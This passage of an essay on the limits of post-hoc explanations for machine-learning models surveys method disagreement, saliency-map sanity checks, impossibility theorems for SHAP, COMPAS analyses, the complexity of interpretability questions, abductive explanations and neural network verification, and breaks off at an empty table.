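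Tests of explanations run into the same difficulty. If deleting the "important" pixels lowers a network's score, the pixels may have mattered, or the network may just handle pictures with missing pixels badly. Sarpong and Commey describe a test called ROAR that tries to separate these possibilities. Researchers delete the inputs that a method ranks highest, train a new model on the altered data, and check whether it loses more accuracy than a model trained with random inputs deleted. The new model has been trained on data with missing inputs, but it is not the model that needed explaining. It may also do well by using a correlated input that the original ignored.

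Developers can avoid the problem during training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on text with words randomly masked, so that a missing word is an ordinary input for it. This cannot help someone who receives a finished black box.

### When methods disagree

Different methods can give conflicting results even when each computes what it should. For the product model at (2, 3), the gradient is 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, which makes $x_1$ look more important. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives 6 for both.

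Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree in practice. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then ran LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. For one dataset, the models used seven inputs about each of 4,937 defendants to predict whether COMPAS rated the defendant as high or low risk. With so few inputs, the researchers could calculate the Shapley values exactly, so sampling noise in SHAP cannot explain the disagreements on that dataset.

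When the researchers explained a neural network's predictions about the defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of the six methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The conflicts were worse for news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP both divided the pictures into patches and ranked the patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, ranked individual pixels, and their rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

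Sarpong and Commey reply that two methods often answer different questions, in which case it makes little sense to ask which is correct. This is a fair explanation of why the numbers differ, but it would reassure users only if they knew which question each method answers and chose accordingly. Krishna and colleagues found little sign that users do this. In their study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient-times-input 7% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently its paper came out, and almost as many concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, 12 used a personal rule of thumb or had no way to resolve them.

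The numbers are small, but choosing between explanations by intuition is a worrying habit. Suppose a hospital had explained the pneumonia network with two methods, and only one showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. A doctor relying on intuition would have discarded that explanation, even though it revealed a dangerous fault.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with a setting for how much agreement to aim for. Agreement makes the output less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps the method fixed and varies the model, and finds that models with matching predictions can get different SHAP values. This difference is not necessarily a fault in SHAP, because two models can reach the same predictions in different ways, and faithful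 explanations of them should then differ too.

### Maps that ignore the network

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests that an explanation of a neural network should pass. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map that depends on what it learned should change a great deal.

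Maps made from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised parts of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however much they randomised. With integrated gradients, the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the class soon bore no relation to the original, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. The method multiplies by the input, so the picture shows through whatever the network does.

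For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned what digits look like. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any trained model, and its output closely resembled some saliency maps.

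In an example that fits this finding, Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a Siberian husky. One is for the class "husky" and the other for "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably think the network had recognised the dog for good reasons, but the flute map supports the wrong answer equally well. Rudin therefore criticises the common practice of showing maps only for the correct class. At best, such a map shows which part of the picture affects the score, but not what the network does with that part.

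*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified the 2018 results somewhat by showing that the outcome depends on the pictures. When a picture contains one object, any map that follows outlines will seem to have found it. The researchers made pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified test.

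Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier, finds that they change substantially, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test cannot support that conclusion, because a map of meaningless noise calculated from the weights would also change when the weights did. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient.

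### Small changes in the input

Critics also object that explanations can change sharply when the input hardly changes. Sarpong and Commey review experiments in which researchers altered images almost imperceptibly, so that the network's prediction stayed nearly the same but the saliency map changed almost arbitrarily. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that such instability is unavoidable when a simple surrogate approximates a complex function, and that in public institutions an unstable explanation is worse than none.

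But an unstable explanation is not necessarily wrong. The CORELS list predicts re-arrest for a 20-year-old man with four prior offences because he is male and aged 18 to 20. A year later, it makes the same prediction because he has more than three prior offences. The reason has changed completely, but both reasons are correct. An explanation should change when the model's grounds for a prediction change, so instability is a problem only when the explanation changes and those grounds do not.

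Patel tested something close to this on a random forest that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000. Without retraining the forest, Patel rounded each person's age to the middle of a band before passing it to the forest, as analysts often do for convenience, and compared explanations for the same 120 people. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people. For 45% to 94%, the class stayed the same, but the share SHAP assigned to age changed by more than it almost ever did when SHAP was simply rerun.

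This is less serious than it sounds, because SHAP varied so little from one run to the next that even a modest change could count as large, and the order of importance of the inputs barely moved. Patel also shows that, for SHAP, rounding the age is equivalent to explaining a slightly different person against slightly different background data, so some change in the explanation is correct. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when only its random numbers changed. In four of the six banding schemes, its weight for age moved no more than it did between ordinary reruns. Anyone who runs LIME once could easily mistake that noise for a fact about the model.

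### Which choices can be settled

Defenders of Shapley values point to the conditions that Lundberg and Lee proved only these values can meet. The proof does settle something. KernelSHAP fits a linear surrogate to altered copies of a case, much as LIME does, but the conditions leave no kernel width to choose. With *d* inputs, a copy that keeps *s* of them must have the weight

$$\pi(s)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

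With seven inputs, a copy that keeps one of them gets a weight of 1/7, and a copy that keeps three gets 1/70. But the shares for all four baselines in the product model's table, including the negative share for $x_1$, satisfy the conditions.

A precise question can often settle the baseline. If a refused applicant asks why others got the loan, the natural baseline is the people the lender approved. Sarpong and Commey argue that the explanation should then depend on the baseline, and that this dependence is a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only possible one. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. This is a good answer to the charge that the methods are arbitrary, provided that someone has asked a precise question. "Why is this defendant high risk?" leaves open whether to compare the defendant with everyone in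 the county, with other defendants of the same age, or with people the model rates as low risk.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested which of eight versions helped people most, using 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, in 3,735 case reviews. None of the versions made decisions reliably more accurate than showing no explanation, so accuracy gave no basis for choosing between them. Participants did find some versions clearer, but their favourite fills in each unknown input separately, ignoring every correlation between inputs, which makes it one of the versions most likely to produce impossible cases.

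An analyst can also vary the settings and keep only the conclusions that survive. *BayLIME* (2020), which holds that "no effective way exists to find the best kernel settings", measures how much an explanation changes across a plausible range of kernel widths. Gaudel and colleagues redesign the sampling so that a very narrow neighbourhood yields the model's gradient instead of zeros. That works for smooth models, but a random forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and uninformative. These checks are useful for catching conclusions that depend on one setting, but they cannot establish that a stable conclusion is true. For example, guided backpropagation was the most stable method that Adebayo and colleagues tested, because it barely depended on the network.

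Enouen and Liu offer a more specific check for SHAP, which is to train an additive model, like the one for pneumonia, on the same data. If the additive model matches the black box's accuracy, interactions between inputs probably matter little and SHAP values are generally trustworthy. If it is much less accurate, as it was in their experiment on recognising birds in photographs, users should be wary of them. The check is sensible, but SHAP passes it only when people could use the additive model itself and read its curves directly.

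## What can a post-hoc explanation establish about a model?

The boldest criticism of post-hoc explanations is Rudin's claim that they "must be wrong". If an explanation matched its model completely, people could use the explanation instead of the model. So if they still need the model, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.

Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that an explanation simpler than the model it explains must give a different output from the model for at least one input. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs. If an explanation matches the model on every input, any program that computes one also computes the other, so the explanation cannot be simpler.

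The theorem only covers explanations that predict the model's output for every input, such as a surrogate for the whole model. The statement that a refused applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 doesn't predict the model's output for anyone else. It leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it can still be true. Rudin argues as if an incomplete explanation were a false one. Rao also proves that an explanation of one region of the inputs can be much simpler than the model and still be accurate there.

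Rudin also argues that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, nobody can trust any of its explanations, because a tenth of them are wrong and nobody knows which tenth. But anyone who can run both models can identify that tenth. If the black box rates a defendant as high risk and the surrogate predicts low risk, the user can discard the explanation for that defendant. The other 90% are more worrying, because the two models may agree for different reasons, and comparing their outputs cannot reveal this.

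### The COMPAS regression

Rudin's example of agreement for the wrong reasons is ProPublica's model of COMPAS, a linear model that included race. The regression, described in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, covers 6,172 defendants and estimates the chance that COMPAS gave someone a medium or high score. Based on its coefficients, that chance is about 18% for a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later arrest, and about 26% for a Black man who is otherwise the same. ProPublica's well-known finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from this difference.

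Rudin calls this regression an explanation model, but ProPublica built it to test whether Black and white defendants with similar records got different scores, not to imitate COMPAS. One of its inputs is whether police arrested the person again in the following two years, which COMPAS could not have known. ProPublica also told readers that race is not one of the 137 questions. But its news story said the test "isolated the effect of race", which readers could easily take as a claim about the formula. Rudin's criticism applies more to that reading than to the test.

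Rudin and colleagues tried to work out how COMPAS uses age and race. According to its documentation, the score falls by a fixed amount for each year of age. They plotted the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with almost no record. If the documentation were right, these points would lie on a straight line. Instead, the lowest raw score fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50. The researchers then subtracted this curve from everyone's score and tried to predict what was left, with and without race. For each model that used race, they found one that did almost as well without it. Their best method had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it.

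They conclude that ProPublica's regression was faulty because it assumed a linear effect of age. But ProPublica's published table sorts defendants into three age bands. These bands have a similar weakness because they treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike, so the coefficient for race can reflect any age difference between Black and white defendants within a band.

The reconstruction is also an inference from outputs, and the researchers admit they cannot verify it. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and they could not predict much of the remaining score with or without race. The list of questions shows whether COMPAS takes race as an input, but not how far answers about jobs or a parent's imprisonment are proxies for race.

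Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The name suits ProPublica's regression. Read as a summary, the regression is evidence of a racial disparity in the scores, regardless of what caused the disparity.

Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that an explanation can be useful without matching the model's workings. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that science relies on idealised models that are literally false. It argues that doctors can gain a "functional understanding" of a black box, which includes the ability to predict how its output will change if a patient's data change. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that post-hoc explanations can also be useful in scientific research, as long as researchers treat them as approximations and test what they suggest.

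This is a reasonable answer to the charge that explanations must be wrong. But an engineer who ignores friction usually knows roughly how large the error will be, while a doctor reading a SHAP value usually has no such estimate. The defence therefore depends on whether an explanation supports conclusions about what the model would do in other cases.

### What SHAP values leave open

For some widely used methods, it often does not. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study attributions with two properties. An attribution is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the baseline:

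$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a loan model uses only income and gives an applicant earning £30,000 a 50% chance of approval. The baseline is an income of £60,000, for which the chance is 70%. Because income is the only input, completeness requires its share to be −20 percentage points. The applicant can't tell from this share whether earning slightly more would help. It would if the chance rises steadily between the two incomes, but the chance could also dip just above £30,000 and recover later, and income's share would still be −20 percentage points.

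Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of inputs. For any share assigned to an input and any behaviour near the case, a moderately rich class of models contains a model with both. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough, because a network can behave in the chosen way near the case and still produce the chosen share through its behaviour elsewhere.

Therefore, no rule for interpreting these shares can reliably determine whether raising an input would raise the output. Let *p* be a rule's lowest chance of being right across all models whose output would rise, and *q* its lowest chance across all models whose output would fall. Then *p* + *q* is at most 1, and guessing by coin toss already gives a sum of 1.

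This is a worst-case result, and hospitals don't choose models to make SHAP fail, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and tested how well each method could be used to predict, for example, whether raising an input slightly would increase the output more than lowering it would. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing on the images.

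These results are more troubling than the theorem because they come from networks trained in the usual way on real data. They also suggest that attractive mathematical properties, such as completeness, do not make an attribution better at answering a user's question. A plain gradient is not complete, but it reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change in an input affects the output.

A more direct approach is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose that an analyst wants to know whether an output responds to an input anywhere within a distance δ above its current value. The model is known to be Lipschitz, which means that its output never changes faster than some rate *L*. A bump of height ε in the output must then be at least 2ε/*L* wide, so a random query lands on it with a probability of at least 2ε/(*L*δ). After *n* queries, the chance of having found the bump is

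$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of finding the bump, and five queries have a 92% chance. If the output does not change at all, the test never raises a false alarm.

The number of queries needed grows quickly when inputs have to change together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that an analyst would need about 20,000 queries for a success rate above 90%. A developer can often run that many, but a defendant whom COMPAS has scored cannot run any.

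The queries also require the limit *L*, because without it a bump could be narrow enough for every query to miss. But the impossibility proof for SHAP and integrated gradients still holds when every model in the class satisfies this limit.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask a more general question in their November 2026 paper: does an explanation tell its reader anything about the model that the prediction alone does not? They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. The reader learns the model's output for a case $x_0$, which leaves the models that give the same output:

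$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

The reader then receives an explanation $\mathcal{E}$, which leaves only those that would also get the same explanation:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

Now draw a random sample *S* of other cases, and list every combination of outputs that the models in each set could give for them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ allows fewer combinations than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$:

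$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

A method only has to rule out a single combination, but common methods fail to do even that when the class of models is broad.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, even with a limit on slope | functions with limits on both slope and curvature |
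| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor (a rule that usually gives the same prediction) | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | trees of any depth, continuous and differentiable functions | trees of limited depth, or Lipschitz functions if the reader also gets the model's score there |
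| Nearest counterfactual | none of these classes | all of these classes |

A small calculation shows why curvature matters. A model with one input outputs 0.6 for some case, and the reader wants to know its output when the input is one unit higher. The reader knows that the slope always lies between −1 and 1, and that the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is at most 0.2 in magnitude. Before any explanation, the new output could be anything from −0.4 to 1.6. The reader then learns from an explanation that the slope at the original case is 0.1. A straight line with that slope gives 0.7, and curvature can shift that by at most ½ × 0.2 × 1² = 0.1, so the new output must lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

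Without the curvature limit, the slope could be 0.1 at the case and change almost to 1 or −1 immediately afterwards. The output one unit away could again be almost anything from −0.4 to 1.6, so knowing the slope at the case doesn't narrow the range. If the slope has no limit either, the output could be any number.

Even with the curvature limit, the explanation becomes less useful with distance. Two units away, the range is 0.4 to 1.2.

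The result for SHAP also holds for additive models whose curves are trees of any depth. For an additive model, SHAP gives exactly the height of each curve at the patient's value, relative to the curve's average. A 70-year-old's SHAP value for age is therefore correct, but it gives only one point on the age curve, which could have any height at 69 or 71. Someone with the pneumonia model's graphs can see the whole curve. This is probably the clearest example of what a readable model shows beyond a correct post-hoc explanation of a single case.

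Counterfactuals have the same problem. If the refused applicant learns that £45,000 would have been enough, a sufficiently irregular model could still refuse someone on £46,000. If £45,000 is the nearest income that would have changed the decision, then every income between £30,000 and £45,000 would have led to a refusal. But search programs usually stop at a change that works without proving that no smaller change would. Some logic-based methods do prove this.

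Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, although for anchors the rules must cover separate regions. Each explanation restricts the model only in places so small that a random sample of other cases will miss them.

So an explanation is informative when its reader already knows that the model is simple, which the explanation itself cannot show. This supports Rudin's distrust of explanations for complicated models, but not her reason for it. The SHAP values in these theorems are exactly right, but people draw mistaken conclusions from them about other cases.

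A model can be simple in the sense these results require and still be too large for anyone to follow. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves, and a neural network with a limit on its curvature can have millions of weights, yet explanations of both can be informative. A developer who could prove such a limit and publish it with each explanation would give users something reliable without making the model transparent. Günther and colleagues recommend adding this kind of information, but they warn that an informative explanation may still be useless in practice because it may rule out only things that nobody cares about.

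### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even if all these problems were solved, a scientist with an accurate model and a faithful account of how it works could not conclude that the world works as the model does. Checking accuracy and faithfulness does not test whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes.

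Oh and Jin describe networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. Researchers showed that the maps were faithful by swapping these markers between images, which changed the networks' outputs far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

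Testing at new hospitals exposed that fault, but it would miss a false clue that predicts disease at every hospital. Suppose that sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones when staff take the X-ray. A network that recognises posture and a network that recognises disease would make the same predictions on every available image. Researchers could tell the two networks apart only by creating an exception, such as an image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture. To do that, they would already have to suspect posture and know how to change it without changing the signs of disease.

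Even a model that predicts perfectly might not work the way the world does. For example, a program that simulates the moon's gravity and one that uses a long enough table of past tides could forecast the same high tides. A faithful description of either program would explain how it makes its forecasts, but only the description of the simulation would also explain why the tides occur.

The argument seems correct, and it applies to transparent models too, since the asthma rule was readable but misleading. Oh and Jin consider the reply that scientists could build known causes into a model's structure. They answer that the scientists would then be supplying that knowledge, not discovering it in the model.

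Oh had defended post-hoc explanations as a source of scientific knowledge two years earlier, and the newer paper narrows that defence. An explanation can suggest how the world might work, but researchers need outside theory or an experiment to find out whether it works that way.

### Finding faults

Developers looking for errors can use an explanation in much the same way, as a suggestion to test, so even an explanation that is often wrong can be useful if it is easy to check. Günther and colleagues say that their theorems do not make explanations useless for debugging or exploring data. In the X-ray case, the saliency maps suggested that the markers mattered, and swapping the markers confirmed it, so nobody had to trust the maps. A developer can likewise test LIME's finding that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" by deleting the word and running the classifier again.

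The definition of "informative" also leaves out some facts that matter to individuals. It concerns how the model behaves on other, randomly drawn cases, so a counterfactual can count as uninformative even if it shows something important about one person's case. If changing only an applicant's sex reverses a refusal, the applicant has evidence of discrimination, however the model treats everyone else.

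The theorems may be too pessimistic in other ways. They concern what a reader can conclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could make some conclusions very probable. They cover data in tables, not text or images. They also assume that inputs vary continuously, so that two people almost never share an exact value, but defendants often share an age or a number of prior offences. Models that are constant on the cells of a fixed grid are a closer match for such data, and SHAP can be informative for those models.

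Explanations are much weaker evidence that a fault is absent than that one is present. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry requirements had no effect on a trial's measure of patient survival. In general, a Shapley value of zero does not support that conclusion, because an input's effects in different circumstances can cancel out. To test it, the researchers would have to change the requirements and recalculate the survival measure.

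## Which properties of a model can be proved, and does readability help?

To show that a model lacks some fault, a person has to check every case the model could be given. This takes a few minutes for the CORELS list, because its rules distinguish three age bands, two sexes and three ranges of prior offences, which makes 18 kinds of adult defendant. The table is an original calculation from the rules as Rudin prints them.

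| Defendant | 0–1 prior offences | 2–3 prior offences | More than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 18–20 | re-arrest | re-arrest | re-arrest |
| Woman, 18–20 | no re-arrest | no re-arrest | re-arrest |
| Man, 21–23 | no re-arrest | re-arrest | re-arrest |
| Woman, 21–23 | no re-arrest | re-arrest | re-arrest |
| Man, 24 or over | no re-arrest | no re-arrest | re-arrest |
| Woman, 24 or over | no re-arrest | no re-arrest | re-arrest |

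Ten of the 18 cells predict re-arrest. Reading each row from left to right shows that a longer record never changes the prediction from re-arrest to no re-arrest. Comparing men with women shows that sex affects the prediction only for people aged 18 to 20 with at most three prior offences. Both statements are guarantees, because they hold for every possible defendant.

The table also shows that, for a woman with two or three prior offences, the list predicts no re-arrest at 18 to 20, re-arrest at 21 to 23, and no re-arrest again from 24. Someone could read the rules several times without noticing this, because it results from two rules combined, neither of which mentions women. It may happen because the data include too few such women for another rule to outweigh the penalty on extra rules. A judge who doubts that risk rises and then falls in this way has a reason to question the list's predictions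 for young women, but the table does not show which prediction is wrong.

Reading the rules and proving these facts were separate steps. A program could have produced the same table without seeing the list's rules, but it would have had to run the list on thousands of combinations of age, sex and record. Knowing the rules reduced the work to 18 cells.

Checking every case soon becomes impossible as models take more inputs. Twenty-eight yes/no inputs have about 268 million combinations, which a computer can check but a person cannot. A hundred have about 10^30, too many for any computer to check. Proving a property of such a model requires a method that avoids trying every case.

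### Which questions have quick answers

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how long a computer needs to answer standard questions about them. The table gives the results for models with yes/no inputs.

| Question about one case | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs would have to change to reverse the output? | quick | quick | hard |
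| Do these inputs, if fixed, guarantee the output? | quick | quick | hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | hard | quick | harder still |
| If these inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others give a "yes"? | quick | hard | hard |

"Quick" means the time needed to answer the question grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no quick method works in every case unless P = NP, which nearly all computer scientists believe is false. The question marked "harder still" would probably stay hard even for a computer that could answer the other hard yes/no questions instantly.

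Checking whether some fixed inputs guarantee a "yes" is easy for a linear model or a tree, but can be hard for a neural network. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a threshold, so a program can set every other input to its worst value and check whether the total still reaches the threshold. In a tree, the program crosses off the branches that contradict the fixed inputs and checks that all the remaining endpoints output "yes". In a neural network, the worst value of one input can depend on all the others, so the program may have to try a huge number of combinations.

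Some properties are hard to compute even for simple models. Counting the input combinations that produce a given result is easy in a decision tree, because each endpoint covers a known number of them. But for a model that adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold, there is no known fast, general way to count the combinations that reach the threshold.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) show in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that, for trees and neural networks, it is easier to find the smallest set of inputs that always determines the output than the smallest set that determines it for one person. For linear models it is harder. Suppose a score gives 4, 6 and 10 points for three answers and 1 point for a fourth, and flags anyone with at least 15 points. The fourth answer can matter, because someone with 4 and 10 points is one short. If the threshold were 14, the fourth answer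 could never change a decision, since no combination of the other three adds up to 13. The weight of 1 is equally readable in both versions, but it does not show whether the fourth answer ever matters. With a hundred inputs and large weights, it can be very difficult to work out whether a given input ever matters, and a court may well want to know this about a defendant's sex.

Combining models by a vote makes questions about them harder to answer. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that every question they studied is hard to answer for an ensemble of just two linear models. With trees, several of the questions can be answered quickly if the ensemble has only a few, but they become hard if it has many, even when each tree is tiny.

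These results measure something different from readability. Two short weighted sums are easy to read but belong to a hard class, while the quick methods work on a tree with a million endpoints, which nobody can read. Barceló and colleagues accept that their notion of interpretability may not be the right one.

Hardness results also concern the worst case. In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) study the type of model that CORELS produces and prove that it is hard even to decide whether a list can ever give a particular output. This is because a list can encode a logic puzzle. Each clue becomes a rule that predicts "no" if the clue is broken, and the last line predicts "yes", so the list can reach "yes" only if some arrangement satisfies all the clues at once. Each rule may be short and clear even when the puzzle is very difficult. However,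 their solver answered such questions efficiently on lists trained from real data.

### Explanations that come with a proof

The explanations that Ignatiev and Marques-Silva compute are called abductive. Take a model $f$ and a case $v$ with output $c$. An abductive explanation is a set $X$ of inputs for which

$$\forall x:\ \Bigl(\bigwedge_{j\in X} x_j=v_j\Bigr)\rightarrow f(x)=c$$

and from which no input can be removed without breaking this condition. Anyone who shares those values gets the same output, whatever their other inputs are. One such set may be larger than another, so finding the smallest of all is a further task.

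The standard method starts with all the inputs and removes them one at a time. After each removal, a solver checks whether the output could now change. If it could, the method puts the input back.

The CORELS list predicts no re-arrest for a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence. Read directly, the list explains this only indirectly, since the prediction follows from none of the first three rules applying to her. The prediction has two abductive explanations, because her age and record together guarantee it, and so do her sex and record. The list predicts re-arrest for a 20-year-old man with four prior offences. A different rule applies once he turns 21, but his record alone guarantees the prediction at either age.

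A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that could reverse the output if they changed. The woman has two of these as well. The output would reverse if she had a longer record, or if she were a man of 18 to 20. Every abductive explanation shares at least one input with every contrastive one, and solvers use this link to list all explanations of both kinds.

Abductive explanations show that post-hoc explanations can give guarantees. They are post-hoc because a separate method produces them from a finished model, but each one is true of every case it covers. Rudin's argument that an explanation must be wrong somewhere does not apply to them or to counterfactuals.

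The guarantee covers only the model's output, which may be mistaken. "Every case" normally includes combinations of inputs that no real person could have, so an explanation may need more inputs than it would if those were excluded. Someone also still has to choose between correct explanations. "She is 30 and has one prior offence" and "she is a woman and has one prior offence" are both correct, but a court would probably react to them very differently.

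### Why even a tree may need explaining

People usually explain a decision tree's output by following the path from the top of the tree to the endpoint that gives the output. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that many of these paths contain conditions that make no difference to the output.

Suppose a hospital admits anyone with at least one of ten danger signs. A decision tree tests one sign at a time, so a patient who has only the last sign tested follows a path with ten conditions, nine of which record that a sign is absent. Those nine are unnecessary, because the tenth sign alone guarantees admission. Izza and colleagues prove that every rearrangement of the tree has a path like this.

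Redundant conditions are common in practice. They appeared in an average of 32.1% of paths in trees from one learning program and 46.9% in trees from another. One path in a large tree trained on thyroid data was 40 steps long, although conditions on five or six inputs were enough. Trees that researchers had optimised to be small also had redundant conditions. In one such tree for the COMPAS data, three of the five paths contained them, and a third of the inputs on those paths were unnecessary.

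Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if being interpretable means giving short explanations. This goes too far as a criticism of transparency, since the full path is still an exact record of how the tree reached its output. But the path can include tests that the output doesn't depend on. A doctor who reads "no fever, no confusion, low blood pressure" could easily think that the absence of fever counted towards admission, even if it made no difference.

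A readable model benefits from a post-hoc method that removes the redundant conditions. The method is fast because trees have a simple structure, taking an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for one program and 0.29 seconds for the other.

### Using structure to make proofs cheaper

Additive models offer a similar advantage even when neural networks compute their curves. A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds the results, much like the pneumonia model without its pairwise terms. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to find the smallest set of inputs that, if held fixed, guarantees an output while the others vary within a stated range.

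Suppose a model outputs "yes" for any total of at least 0, and a patient's total is 5. A solver examines each curve separately and finds that the four inputs could lower the total by at most 4, 3, 1 and 0.5. Fixing the first input is enough to guarantee a "yes", because the other three could lower the total by only 4.5. Fixing only the second is not enough, because the other three could lower the total by 5.5. The method sorts the inputs by their largest possible effect and then searches for the cut-off, so it needs far fewer checks than a search through every set of inputs. An ordinary network does not allow this sorting, because the effect of one input depends on the others.

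On a breast cancer dataset, the new method's explanations averaged 4 inputs and took 36 seconds each. The standard method, which guarantees only that no single input can be dropped, averaged more than 16 inputs and took over ten minutes. On a home-credit dataset, the new method took 318 seconds, compared with 146 for one version of the standard method, but its explanations were about a third as long.

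Bassan and colleagues also tested how reliable explanations are when they come from looking at curves instead of from proofs. Users normally see a plot made from sampled points, so the researchers replaced each proof with a check at 1,000 evenly spaced points. The resulting explanations took only seconds to compute, but a solver could confirm just 31% of them on one credit dataset and 25% on another. A narrow dip between two points can reverse the output without showing in the plot. Only curves that can bend anywhere have this problem, because if a curve consists of a finite number of steps, a program can list them all.

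### Verifying networks that nobody can read

A neural network verifier takes a trained network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range or to find a counterexample, and neither requires a person to understand the network's weights. The verifier may run out of time before it does either.

A small example shows the basic method. A network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes $x$, another computes $1-x$, and the output is their sum, which is always 1. The verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest approach tracks the range of each unit separately. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the calculated output range is 0 to 2, which is too wide to prove the limit. The verifier then splits the input range in half. For $x$ between 0 and 0.5, the first hidden unit lies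 between 0 and 0.5 and the second between 0.5 and 1, so the output is at most 1.5. The other half gives the same limit, which completes the proof. The best tools calculate tighter limits, but they also split difficult problems into easier parts.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the tasks that researchers set for such tools in July 2026. They include the following:

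| Network | Size | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
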